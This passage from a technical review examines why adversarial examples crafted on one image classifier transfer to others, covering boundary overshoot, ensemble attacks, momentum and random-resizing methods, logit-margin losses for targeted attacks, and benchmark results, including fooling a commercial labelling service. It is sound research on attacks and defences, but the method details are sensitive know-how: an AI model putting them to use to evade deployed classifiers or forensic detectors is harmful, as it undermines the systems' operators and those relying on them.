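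Other evidence suggests that the original image is a poor place to look for a direction that transfers. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) studied random resizing and padding, the technique behind DI²-FGSM. In all eight of its pairs of source and victim, outcomes for individual images tracked alignment averaged along the attack's path but not alignment at the original image. Random resizing raised average transfer from 44% to 59% with an ordinary ImageNet source, but lowered it from 76% to 66% with an adversarially trained one. As a candidate explanation, Jiang and Chen suggest that averaging over resized copies removes noise from an ordinary network's gradient, while a robust network's gradient has little noise to remove, so resizing only distorts its direction.

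The useful directions therefore seem to appear on the way to the boundary, once the attack has moved some distance from the original image. They need not lie deep inside the wrong region, since Zeng and colleagues took their gradients on the correct side of the boundary. Their attack changed the direction in which the image moved but kept the same limit on how far it could move.

### How much overshoot an attack needs

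For models that are close to linear, the derivation gives the overshoot that transfer requires. If the source's boundary is at distance $d_s$ along the source's gradient, the attack must continue past it by more than

$$\frac{d_v}{R} - d_s$$

In the example with two linear classifiers, the required overshoot is 0.5 at an alignment of 0.8 and 18 at an alignment of 0.1. When the victim's boundary comes first, the value is negative and no overshoot is needed.

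For one source and one image, depth past the source's boundary is the length of the perturbation minus a constant, so greater depth predicts better transfer. This does not hold between sources, because both $d_s$ and $R$ change. For example, of the two linear SVMs, the one whose boundary was easier to cross was the worse source.

The source's confidence doesn't appear in the formula because dividing by the source's gradient norm removes the scale of its scores. Raising kappa still helps on a given source because it lengthens the perturbation, but how much it helps depends on the alignment. At an alignment of 0.8, increasing the length from 3 to 4 lowers the victim's score from −0.4 to −1.2. At an alignment of 0.1, the same increase lowers it from 1.7 to 1.6, and the victim still answers correctly.

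## ImageNet classifiers: when greater depth on the source model does not help

On ImageNet, one attack can fool the source model far more often than another with the same budget and still fool fewer other models. This is the main evidence against the view that an example transfers better the further it goes past the source model's decision boundary. But in experiments on the same kinds of network, small perturbations failed to transfer and large ones succeeded, so the view isn't entirely wrong.

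### Short and long perturbations on five networks

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets on 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. Their main attack ran an optimiser for 100 steps to lower the probability that the source model assigned to the true class. They did not penalise the perturbation's length, so the optimiser's step size largely determined how far each image moved.

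They measured that movement as the root-mean-square (RMS) change in pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. For images of a fixed size, the RMS change is proportional to the $L_2$ length of the movement. The table shows averages over all 20 pairs of source and victim.

| Perturbation | RMS change | Fooled the source | Fooled the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, small steps | 1.2 to 1.6 | 100% | 8% |
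| Optimiser, large steps | about 23 | 100% | 80% |
| One step along the gradient | about 23.5 | 97% | 82% |
| One step along the gradient's sign | about 23 | 93% | 74% |
| Random noise | about 23.6 | – | 23% |

The first two rows agree with the experiments on kappa. Short perturbations fooled the source every time and hardly transferred, while perturbations more than ten times as long usually did. The third row is less favourable to the simple view. A single step along the gradient fooled the source slightly less often than 100 optimised steps of about the same length, yet it transferred just as well. (With 100 images per pair, a difference of two percentage points means little.)

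A longer perturbation can also stop an adversarial example from transferring. As Liu and colleagues moved one image along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's label for it soon became wrong, then correct again, and switched several more times before staying wrong.

### The hole in VGG-16's correct region

To compare the five networks' decision boundaries, Liu and colleagues plotted them on a plane through one photograph, $x$, of an anemone fish. One axis, $\delta_1$, was VGG-16's gradient direction, and the other, $\delta_2$, was a random direction perpendicular to it. They coloured each point $(u, v)$ by the label that a network gave to the image $x + u\,\delta_1 + v\,\delta_2$.

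The average cosine between any two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, which had suggested that the plots would differ a lot. Two random directions in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the gradients agree more than they would by chance, but far too little for the linear formula to predict the transfer rates in the table.

In the plots, however, the five boundaries nearly coincided. All five networks stopped recognising the fish after a fairly short movement along VGG-16's gradient, and after a longer one in a random direction. They also soon stopped recognising it when the image moved against the gradient, which would have made VGG-16 more certain of the right answer if its loss were linear. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the image moves. The boundary the networks share lies beyond the region where the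 original gradient is a useful guide.

Only the plot for VGG-16 had a small hole inside the correct region where the network gave a wrong label. An image in the hole fools VGG-16 but is well inside the correct region of the other four networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes partly explain why adversarial examples with small perturbations exist but don't transfer well.

A hole also shows how greater depth could fail to help. Moving an image from the edge of the hole to its centre takes it further past VGG-16's boundary, but not past the boundary that the networks share. Depth would help only when the attacker has crossed a boundary that the victim also has, and the attacker can't tell this from the source model alone. This evidence comes from one photograph and one plane, so it doesn't show how common such holes are.

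### Attacking several models at once

An attacker can avoid holes in one network by attacking several networks together, because a hole in one is unlikely to appear at the same place in all the others. For a chosen wrong class $t$, the ensemble attack of Liu and colleagues solves

$$\text{minimise over } x': \quad -\log\Big( \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, F^{(i)}_t(x') \Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

Here $F^{(i)}_t$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to class $t$, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one, and $d$ measures the change to the image. The untargeted version lowers the combined probability of the true class instead. In each of 100 rounds, the attack computes an update from each model and adds the sum of the updates to the image.

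If the gradients of four models are perpendicular and equally long, a step along their sum has a cosine of 0.5 with each gradient. Under the linear approximation, this step raises all four losses at once, each half as fast as a direct attack on that model would.

They held out each network in turn as the victim and attacked the other four. For comparison, the second column gives the optimiser's best result from any single source.

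| Victim | Untargeted, best single source | Untargeted, other four together | Chosen class, other four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 11% |

The untargeted ensemble examples had an RMS change of about 17, compared with about 23 for the single-source examples. They transferred at least as well with a perturbation about a quarter smaller, so crossing four models' boundaries helped transfer more than going farther past one model's boundary.

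The targeted results support this. With a single source model, increasing the RMS change from about 23 to about 31 did almost nothing. The victim chose the attacker's class at most 4% of the time at the smaller length and at most 5% at the larger. With the ensemble, at a nearly equal length of about 30, the victim chose the attacker's class between 11% and 46% of the time.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) report in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that averaging the models' logits worked better than averaging their probabilities or losses.

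### Eighteen networks compared

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, by Su, Zhang and colleagues, covers many more networks. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, leaving out those that the source misclassified, and tried them on all 306 ordered pairs of 18 networks. They used the one-step and iterative sign methods, the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD-L1, a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For untargeted attacks, they found that

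- the one-step method transferred at least as well as the iterative method, followed by EAD-L1 and then Carlini-Wagner;
- a larger budget improved transfer for both sign methods;
- fewer iterations usually improved transfer for the iterative method;
- a higher kappa improved transfer slightly for Carlini-Wagner, which still did much worse than the iterative method.

The attacks in this ranking changed the images by different amounts, which may explain why raising kappa helped so little here when it took transfer from almost nothing to over 80% in the earlier experiments. The sign methods could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or about 77 levels out of 255, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches the required margin.

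In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) criticise such comparisons, including those of Su and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, because researchers usually test each attack at only one or a few settings. An attack may transfer better only because it changes the image more. On a sample image, the first successful perturbation from a contrast-lowering attack was about 100 times as long as DeepFool's first.

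The way Su and colleagues counted transfers may also have hidden some of kappa's effect. They divided the number of transfers by all attempts, including those that failed on the source model, and such failures became common at high kappa. With kappa at 40, the attack almost never succeeded on one MobileNet (a small network for phones), even though that network was among the easiest to fool with a small perturbation. Su and colleagues attribute this to the different ranges of the networks' logits.

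Transfer also depended on the type of network. The iterative method's examples almost always fooled networks of the same design with different numbers of layers, whether ResNets, DenseNets or VGG networks, but the rates could be much lower across designs. The iterative method therefore seems to exploit weaknesses shared within a family of networks, and moving an example further past one network's boundary may mostly exploit those weaknesses more thoroughly.

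### More steps, less transfer

At a fixed budget, the iterative method raises the source model's loss more than a single step does and fools the source model almost every time, but it often transfers worse. Wiyatno and colleagues summarise the pattern by saying that stronger attacks are typically less transferable.

Dong and colleagues compared a one-step and an iterative attack method on Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152, using each model as the source for attacks on the other three. On average, the one-step method fooled the source 65% of the time and the other models 29% of the time. The iterative method fooled the source 99.5% of the time but the other models only 24% of the time, and it transferred worse than the one-step method in ten of the twelve pairings.

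Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, used the same four networks with a budget of 15 out of 255 and 18 iterations. Transfer fell from 24% with one step to 16% with the iterative method, and it fell in all twelve pairings.

Part of the explanation may be that the iterative method produces a shorter perturbation in the $L_2$ norm than the one-step method does under the same $L_\infty$ budget. The one-step method moves almost every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, so its perturbation is about as long as the budget allows. In the version that Dong and colleagues describe, the iterative method takes $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$, so a pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the signs were random over ten steps, a typical pixel would move only about a third of $\epsilon$.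 Real gradients are more consistent than that, but any reversal shortens the perturbation, and more steps allow more reversals.

This could explain some of the drop in transfer. It could also explain some of the advantage Su and colleagues found from using fewer iterations, since they too divided the budget by the number of steps. It is consistent with the first table, where the RMS changes were about equal and the optimiser transferred a little better than the one-step sign method.

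Dong et al. and Xie et al. instead explain the puzzle as overfitting. In their analogy, the attacker adjusts pixels as training adjusts weights, the source model corresponds to the training data, and the victim models correspond to the test data. The one-step method underfits because it assumes that the loss is linear over the whole perturbation. The iterative method overfits because it follows the gradient at every step and can end on a peak in the loss that only the source has.

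Overfitting to the source model is a plausible explanation, and it fits both the hole in VGG-16's correct region and the high transfer within model families. But saying that an attack overfits the source is close to saying that it works on the source and not elsewhere, so attacks that try to reduce overfitting provide better evidence for the explanation.

These experiments measure how often each attack fools each model, but not how far the adversarial examples are from the source model's decision boundary. An example can have a large logit margin and still be close to that boundary if the margin changes steeply around it. The results are therefore direct evidence against the claim that higher confidence on the source model improves transfer, but only indirect evidence against the claim that greater distance from the boundary does.

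### One-step and multi-step attacks of equal length

Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, compared one-step attacks with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, all with an RMS change of about 25. The victim was GoogLeNet, and the sources included a ResNet-50, a DenseNet, the two together, and a small ResNet-18 (the student) trained on the output probabilities of the two larger networks (the teachers). One version of the student switched teachers every four epochs, and another learned from both at once.

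| Source | One step along the gradient | One step along its sign | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69% | 78% | 93% |
| DenseNet | 67% | 76% | 91% |
| Both teachers together | 69% | 77% | 96% |
| Student, alternating teachers | 78% | 86% | 95% |
| Student, joint teachers | 73% | 83% | 93% |
| GoogLeNet itself (direct attack) | 80% | 88% | 100% |

PGD transferred better than either one-step attack from every source. Dong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet at a fixed $L_\infty$ budget. The equal lengths probably contributed to the difference. The comparison is imperfect because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and the perturbations were large.

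One-step attacks crafted on the student with alternating teachers were nine percentage points better than those crafted on the two teachers together, and almost as good as a direct attack on GoogLeNet. With PGD, this advantage disappeared.

To look for the reason, Pradhan and colleagues made plots like those of Liu and colleagues around a photograph of a cat. Close to the photograph, the student's boundary nearly matched GoogLeNet's. Farther out, the region that the student classified correctly was small and almost round, while the teachers' regions were wide and irregular. They conclude that the student had learned the nearby part of the boundary, which determines the first step, but not the distant parts that PGD may reach.

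This is a reasonable guess from limited evidence. The plots show one image, and the study has only one victim. It also has no ordinary ResNet-18 for comparison, so the one-step advantage might come from the small architecture rather than the teachers. The one-percentage-point difference under PGD is much smaller than the variation among students trained with other settings, whose PGD results ranged from 83% to 95%.

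### Momentum and random resizing

Dong and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by giving the iterative method a memory of its earlier gradients. At each step, the attack updates a running total $g$ and moves the image along its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The attack starts with $g_0 = 0$ and uses the step size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$. Dividing each gradient by its $L_1$ norm keeps an unusually large one from dominating the total. The factor $\mu$ controls how quickly the weight of past gradients decays. With $\mu = 0$ the attack is the ordinary iterative method, and with $\mu = 1$ every past gradient keeps its full weight.

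Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient over five steps is 3, −1, 2, −1 and 1, in arbitrary units. The ordinary method moves the pixel up, down, up, down and up, ending one step above where it started. With $\mu = 1$ the running totals are 3, 2, 4, 3 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time and uses the whole budget. In this example momentum keeps the pixel moving in one direction despite brief reversals of the gradient, and it also makes the perturbation longer.

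Xie and colleagues took the idea of changing the input at random from data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images to prevent overfitting. Their attack is DI²-FGSM, which Li and colleagues later tested on forensic detectors. Each step works as follows:

1. With probability $p$, resize the current image from 299 pixels across to a random size below 330, then pad it with zeros at random to 330 by 330. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
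2. Compute the source's loss gradient through this version of the image.
3. Move the image itself along the sign of that gradient and clip it to the budget.

The attack replaces $\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)$ with $\nabla_x J(T(x'_t; p), y)$, where $T(\cdot\,; p)$ is the random transformation, and uses $p = 0.5$. At $p = 1$, the examples tended to transfer better but fooled the source model less often. Among the transformations tested, which included rotating and flipping the image, resizing with padding gave the best transfer.

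The two techniques combine easily because the momentum formula can use the transformed gradient. The table shows the results of Xie and colleagues, averaged over the four source models. The last column covers three victim models trained on adversarial examples from several models.

| Attack | Fooled the source | Fooled ordinary victims | Fooled defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 57% | 24% | 7.4% |
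| Iterative | 99% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Iterative, random resizing | 99% | 37% | 6.6% |
| Iterative, momentum | 99% | 41% | 10.7% |
| Iterative, both | 99% | 65% | 18.5% |

Against undefended models, either technique alone is enough to make the iterative attack transfer better than the one-step attack. Against defended models, the iterative attack with random resizing alone still transfers slightly worse than the one-step attack. One of the four iterative attacks transfers four times as well as another, but all four fooled the source model about equally often, so the source model's error rate does not reveal this difference.

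The one-step method already produces nearly the longest perturbation that the budget allows, so the improvement over it can't come from length. Momentum and resizing must have led the attack in a better direction. This supports the overfitting explanation, although part of momentum's advantage over the plain iterative method may come from longer perturbations.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports that an adaptive version of the momentum update improved the average success of several momentum attacks, and claims the best transfer so far among attacks of this type.

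### More than one hundred attacks under the same conditions

Claims like this are hard to compare because papers use different baselines and settings. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed over one hundred transfer attacks and tested them in a common framework. They sorted the attacks into six groups. Five are defined by what the attack changes (the gradient calculation, the input image, the loss function, the source model, or the number of source models), and the sixth uses a trained generator to produce the perturbations.

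Most of the untargeted tests used ResNet-50 as the source model, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten iterations, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The undefended victim models were three convolutional networks and four transformers. Five other victim models had defences, such as adversarial training or a step that tries to remove the perturbation before classification.

The table shows the basic methods and some of the best. Its averages exclude the source model, which Wang and colleagues include in theirs.

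| Attack | Fooled the source | Seven ordinary victims | Five defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 29% | 29% |
| Iterative | 99.6% | 20% | 25% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 34% | 32% |
| Momentum with random resizing | 98.7% | 51% | 38% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 87% | 60% |
| DRA | 94.3% | 88% | 82% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 96% | 82% |

MEF, the best of the attacks that change the gradient calculation, searches for points where the loss stays high throughout the surrounding neighbourhood. DRA retrains the source model so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training data more closely. OPS, the best untargeted attack overall, combines image transformations with random perturbations.

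The puzzle therefore still holds for the basic methods, against both old and newer victim models. The iterative method fooled the source model twice as often as the one-step method but transferred less well. However, the best iterative attacks now transfer over three times as well as a one-step attack with the same budget, so fooling the source does not in general trade off against fooling other models.

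Attacking several models at once also remains effective. With momentum and only ResNet-50 as the source, average success against the four transformers was 23%. It rose to 54% when Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and the three other convolutional networks together.

The benchmark also exposed faults in earlier evaluations. Some newer attacks do worse than older ones they should have been compared with. Variance tuning, which adjusts the gradient using nearby points, averaged 53% when combined with momentum, while two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36% and 40%. These averages include the source model. Some papers compared input-transformation attacks with gradient-based ones, which are often weaker, instead of with other input transformations.

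Testing only on ordinary victims can also give the wrong ranking of attacks. An attack that optimises the perturbation over shifted copies of the image did slightly worse than plain momentum on the seven ordinary victims. But against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, that attack succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 13% for momentum.

Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success. Nearly all the attacks scored about 40% or a little more against the adversarially trained network, even those that did badly elsewhere, and much of that 40% is probably the network's ordinary error rate. The attacks also use different amounts of computation in ten iterations, because several of them average the gradients of many altered copies at each step.

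One attack even fooled some victims more often than it fooled the source. DeCoWA, which bends and stretches the image before computing each gradient, fooled the source, ResNet-50, on 92.6% of images, but VGG-16 on 98.7% and MobileNet on 97.7%. VGG-16 must therefore have misclassified at least 6% of the examples while ResNet-50 still classified them correctly. VGG-16 might have misclassified some of these images without the attack, but the rest transferred despite having no depth on the source model.

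## Targeted attacks and the size of the logit margin

A targeted attack succeeds on a victim model only if the victim predicts the class the attacker chose. Suppose the victim assigns an altered image a logit of 5 for the true class, 5.5 for the attacker's class and 6 for some other class. An untargeted attack has succeeded because the prediction is wrong, but a targeted attack has failed. On ImageNet, the attacker's class must have a higher logit than all 999 others, so the image has to land in that class's region of the victim's input space rather than anywhere outside the true class's region.

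In early ImageNet experiments by Liu and colleagues, targeted attacks made with a single source model got victim models to choose the attacker's class at most 5% of the time. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* estimated how often each image's adversarial examples would transfer. For targeted attacks, the average was 0.02 and no image exceeded 0.6. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) suggests that transfer gets worse as the target gets more specific, which would explain why targeted attacks on speech recognition rarely transfer. There are about $10^{26}$ possible targets if the target is a sequence of five English words, compared with ten labels in CIFAR-10.

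An attacker can try to compensate by pushing the image deeper into the chosen class's region on the source model, but the usual loss function is badly suited to this.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

For a chosen class $t$, the cross-entropy loss is $J = -\log F_t(x')$, and the attack tries to lower it. In terms of the logits,

$$J = -Z_t + \log \sum_j e^{Z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial Z_t} = -(1 - F_t), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial Z_i} = F_i \quad (i \neq t)$$

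All of these derivatives approach zero as the chosen class's probability approaches 1. With two classes, the numbers are as follows.

| Probability of the chosen class | Logit margin | Gradient factor, $1 - F_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |

Doubling the margin from 4.6 to 9.2 makes the gradient 100 times smaller.

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the average gap between the target class's logit and the logits of the 20 strongest other classes for 50 adversarial examples made on ResNet-50. The gap grew quickly for a few iterations and then levelled off at a value they estimated to be about 10. After that, the highest logits all fell together.

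However, a shrinking gradient can't fully explain the stall. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, and momentum rescales each gradient. A gradient 10,000 times smaller therefore moves the image just as far, unless it rounds to zero.

The direction of the gradient may matter more. A network's last layer computes each logit as $Z_i = W_i \cdot \phi + b_i$, where $\phi$ is the list of features from the layers before it and $W_i$ holds the weights for class $i$. Rearranging the gradient that Weng and colleagues derive gives

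$$\nabla_\phi J = -(1 - F_t)\Big( W_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i W_i \Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{F_i}{1 - F_t}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of the remaining probability that goes to rival class $i$. The factor $1 - F_t$ affects only the gradient's size. The bracket sets its direction, towards the chosen class and away from the rivals in proportion to their shares. If one rival has most of the remaining probability, much of the attack goes into lowering that rival's logit. A different loss can therefore change the direction of a sign-based attack, even though the attack doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

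### Maximising a single logit

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, replaced the cross-entropy loss with the negative of the target class's logit, $-Z_t$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $Z_t$ is always −1, so it does not shrink as $Z_t$ grows. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe the aim as pushing the image "deep into the territory of the target class".

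They attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each with an assigned target class, within an $L_\infty$ budget of 16 out of 255. The attack ran for 300 iterations with a step size of 2, taking about three seconds per image. Earlier targeted attacks typically stopped after 20 iterations or fewer. Every attack also used momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing that imitates small shifts of the image. These are some of the targeted transfer rates after 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

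| Source and victim | Cross-entropy, 20 / 100 / 300 | Logit loss, 20 / 100 / 300 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1% | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4% | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 7.7 / 10.8 / 10.9% | 13.5 / 35.3 / 38.7% |
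| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1% | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2% |
| Inception v3 to DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9% | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3% |

After 20 iterations, the two losses performed almost equally on the first pair. Over the next 280 iterations, the cross-entropy attack gained 16 percentage points and the logit attack gained 43, as would be expected if cross-entropy stalls and the logit loss doesn't.

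The choice of models mattered at least as much as the loss. The logit attack's success rate against DenseNet-121 ranged from 5% to 73%, depending on the source model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNets and DenseNets are good sources because of their skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers. Inception v3 was hard to attack from every source.

The logit loss helped most when the target was unlikely. Zhao and colleagues ranked the classes by the model's predictions for the original image and chose targets of different ranks. For the second-ranked class, attacks using cross-entropy transferred slightly more often than those using the logit loss, at 90% compared with 84%. For the last of the 1,000 classes, the rates were 25% with cross-entropy and 53% with the logit loss. Moving far into the target region therefore seems to matter little when the original image is already close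 to it.

The loss also mattered little when the attacker had several source models similar to the victim, with cross-entropy averaging 87.7% after 100 iterations and the logit loss 88.1%. The logit loss was clearly better when no source shared the victim's architecture. Zhao and colleagues also tested examples made on four networks against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, using 100 images. Both losses removed the correct label from 51% of the images, but the target label appeared for 18% with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy.

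### Scaling the logits

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits so that the softmax would saturate later. They tried three methods:

- **Temperature scaling** divides every logit by a constant $T$, as in defensive distillation. If ordinary cross-entropy stalls at a margin of $v$, the scaled version should stall at $T$ times $v$. In the two-class example, a margin of 9.2 gives a gradient factor of about 0.03 with $T = 5$, compared with 0.0001 without scaling.
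- **The adaptive margin** divides the logits at each step by the current gap between the top two. Once the chosen class leads, its scaled lead over the nearest rival is always 1. Its probability can then never exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so $1 - F_t$ stays above 0.27.
- **The cosine variant** drops cross-entropy and reduces the angle between the image's features and the chosen class's weights, by minimising

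$$-\frac{W_t \cdot \phi}{\|W_t\| \, \|\phi\|}$$

They used the same budget, step size, number of iterations and input transformations as Zhao and colleagues, and averaged the results over five runs. They plotted the margins as curves, so the table describes the trend. The transfer rates are those after 300 iterations.

| Loss | Logit margin on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
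|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | levels off at about 10 | 42.7% | 29.1% | 0.3% |
| Logit loss | keeps rising | 71.8% | 62.4% | 13.9% |
| Temperature 5 | keeps rising | 77.8% | 66.1% | 7.8% |
| Temperature 20 | keeps rising, much like the logit loss | 74.3% | 63.6% | 13.8% |
| Adaptive margin | larger than with cross-entropy | 76.5% | 65.7% | 14.5% |
| Cosine | not given | 77.2% | 65.2% | 0.5% |
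| Temperature 5 and cosine | not given | 82.4% | 72.2% | 2.3% |

The temperature results come closest to a test of how transfer changes as the margin grows. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, transfer was 19.5% at a temperature of 0.5, 42.7% at 1, 67.7% at 2 and 77.8% at 5. If the stalling point scales with temperature as expected, these settings correspond to maximum margins of about 5, 10, 20 and 50. Raising the temperature further didn't help, and at 100 transfer fell to 72.3%, almost the same as with the logit loss.

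That last similarity follows from the gradient formula. A very high temperature spreads the remaining probability evenly over the rival classes, so their weights nearly cancel out, leaving only $W_t$, the direction the logit loss follows. The best results came from intermediate temperatures, where the gradient still pushes somewhat harder against the strongest rivals.

No method was best in every setting. The cosine variant almost never transferred from VGG-16, and Weng and colleagues do not explain why. The adaptive margin transferred well from VGG-16 but did poorly on unlikely targets. Its transfer rate was 23% when the target was the lowest-ranked class, compared with 66% for the cosine variant and 52% for the logit loss.

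Temperature scaling also helped an attack that trains a network to generate the perturbations. With ResNet-50 as the source, a temperature of 5 raised the average success rate on the four victim models from 76% to 90%, while the success rate on the source rose only from 97% to 99%.

### How much of this is due to the margin?

These experiments control the size of the perturbation better than those with kappa, where a larger margin always came with a larger perturbation. Here the maximum change per pixel stayed at 16 out of 255 while the loss function changed. With steps of 2, a pixel can reach that limit in eight steps, so most of the attacks' 300 iterations probably rearranged the perturbation instead of enlarging it.

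The control isn't perfect, because perturbations with the same $L_\infty$ budget can still differ in $L_2$ length, and neither study reports those lengths. The size of the budget also matters. In a test with ten target classes, halving the budget from 16 to 8 reduced the logit attack's success rate from 76% to 45% when adversarial examples were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. With four ResNets as sources, the rate fell only from 99% to 93%.

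Part of the improvement over earlier work also comes from running the attack for longer. On the first pair in the table from Zhao and colleagues, 20 iterations of cross-entropy gave a success rate of 27%. Changing only the loss raised this to 29%, and changing only the number of iterations raised it to 43%, but changing both raised it to 73%. The combined gain is more than the sum of the separate gains, so it makes little sense to credit the whole increase to the loss function.

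Zhao and colleagues found that, with cross-entropy, random resizing of the input alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or gradient smoothing alone barely helped. All the attacks in both tables used all three techniques, so a larger margin may help only when something else keeps the attack from overfitting to the source model.

The Carlini-Wagner loss rewards the margin directly, but Zhao and colleagues reported in the earlier version of their paper that it did 20% worse on average than the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the source. This is evidence against treating the margin as the cause, because the Carlini-Wagner loss should then do best. In the final version, they found that raising kappa generally improved the Carlini-Wagner loss up to a point and then made it worse. They suspect that suppressing the other classes interferes with raising the chosen one.

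The success of the cosine variant also suggests that the direction of the features may matter more than the size of the margin. Doubling the features $\phi$ roughly doubles the logits and the margin but leaves the cosine unchanged. Scaling up the features therefore doesn't improve the cosine loss, yet on ResNet-50 it transferred as well as the losses that do improve with scaling. Zhao and colleagues noticed that when they removed the budget, the perturbations began to resemble the target class. They interpret this as evidence that targeted transfer depends on features that different models, and people, recognise.

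A cleaner test would hold the loss and the attack fixed and vary only how confidently the source misclassifies the example. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) unintentionally came close to this in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*. They used a generative model to make new pictures of an object, such as a particular dog, aiming for pictures that ResNet-50 would assign to a chosen class. For each object and target class, they generated ten candidates and kept one of those in which the target ranked highest. They broke ties with either a conservative rule, which took the candidate with the lowest softmax probability for the target, or an aggressive rule, which took the one with the highest.

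Both rules fooled the source model in 97.8% of 780 cases. On DenseNet-161, the target class was among the top five predictions for 90 of the aggressive examples but only 30 of the conservative ones. The aggressive rule also did better on all the other victim models, so confidence on the source helps predict transfer. But this attack has no perturbation budget, and human judges rated the aggressive examples less similar to the original object, with a score of 0.88 compared with 0.97 for the conservative ones. The aggressive examples may have transferred better partly because they had changed more.

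*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) analyzes the question theoretically using the softmax margin of a hypothetical ideal classifier. It assumes that real victim models differ from this classifier by a limited amount on average. For example, if the ideal margin is $\gamma$ and victims' margins differ from it by at most $B$ on average, then at least a share $1 - B/\gamma$ of victims will choose the target class. This is a good reason to want a large margin on the ideal classifier, but an attacker can measure only the source model's margin, and an example that overfits the source may have a large margin only on that model.

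### Targeted transfer in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks have mostly improved targeted transfer by means other than increasing the logit margin. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) takes a finished adversarial example and adjusts the features it produces inside the source network, averaging over the adjustment steps. For transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, this raised the success rate of a cross-entropy attack from 11% to 50%. Zhao and colleagues had reached 39% on the same pair with the logit loss. The comparison is rough because the two studies chose their target classes differently, but an attack that starts from cross-entropy can evidently transfer well.

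*Everywhere Attack* (2025) attacks the whole image and many small regions within it. If the victim model relies on a different part of the image than the source model does, that part should still contain evidence for the target class.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested these ideas with the same perturbation budget, victims and ResNet-50 source as its untargeted attacks, but with 300 iterations instead of ten. The table shows how often each model predicted the target class. The averages leave out the defended victims, and ViT is one of the four transformers.

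| Attack | Source | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100% | 7% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| Logit calibration | 56.5% | 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 55% | 42% | 21.6% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 60% | 49% | 23.0% |
| L2T | 100% | 83% | 74% | 41.5% |

Po+Trip is an older loss designed to stop the gradient from vanishing. Logit calibration is Weng and colleagues' method. CFM mixes the adversarial image's internal features with those of ordinary images, and L2T is an input-transformation attack from research on untargeted attacks. L2T did better than Everywhere on every undefended victim in Wang and colleagues' results, although they call Everywhere the best of the input-transformation attacks.

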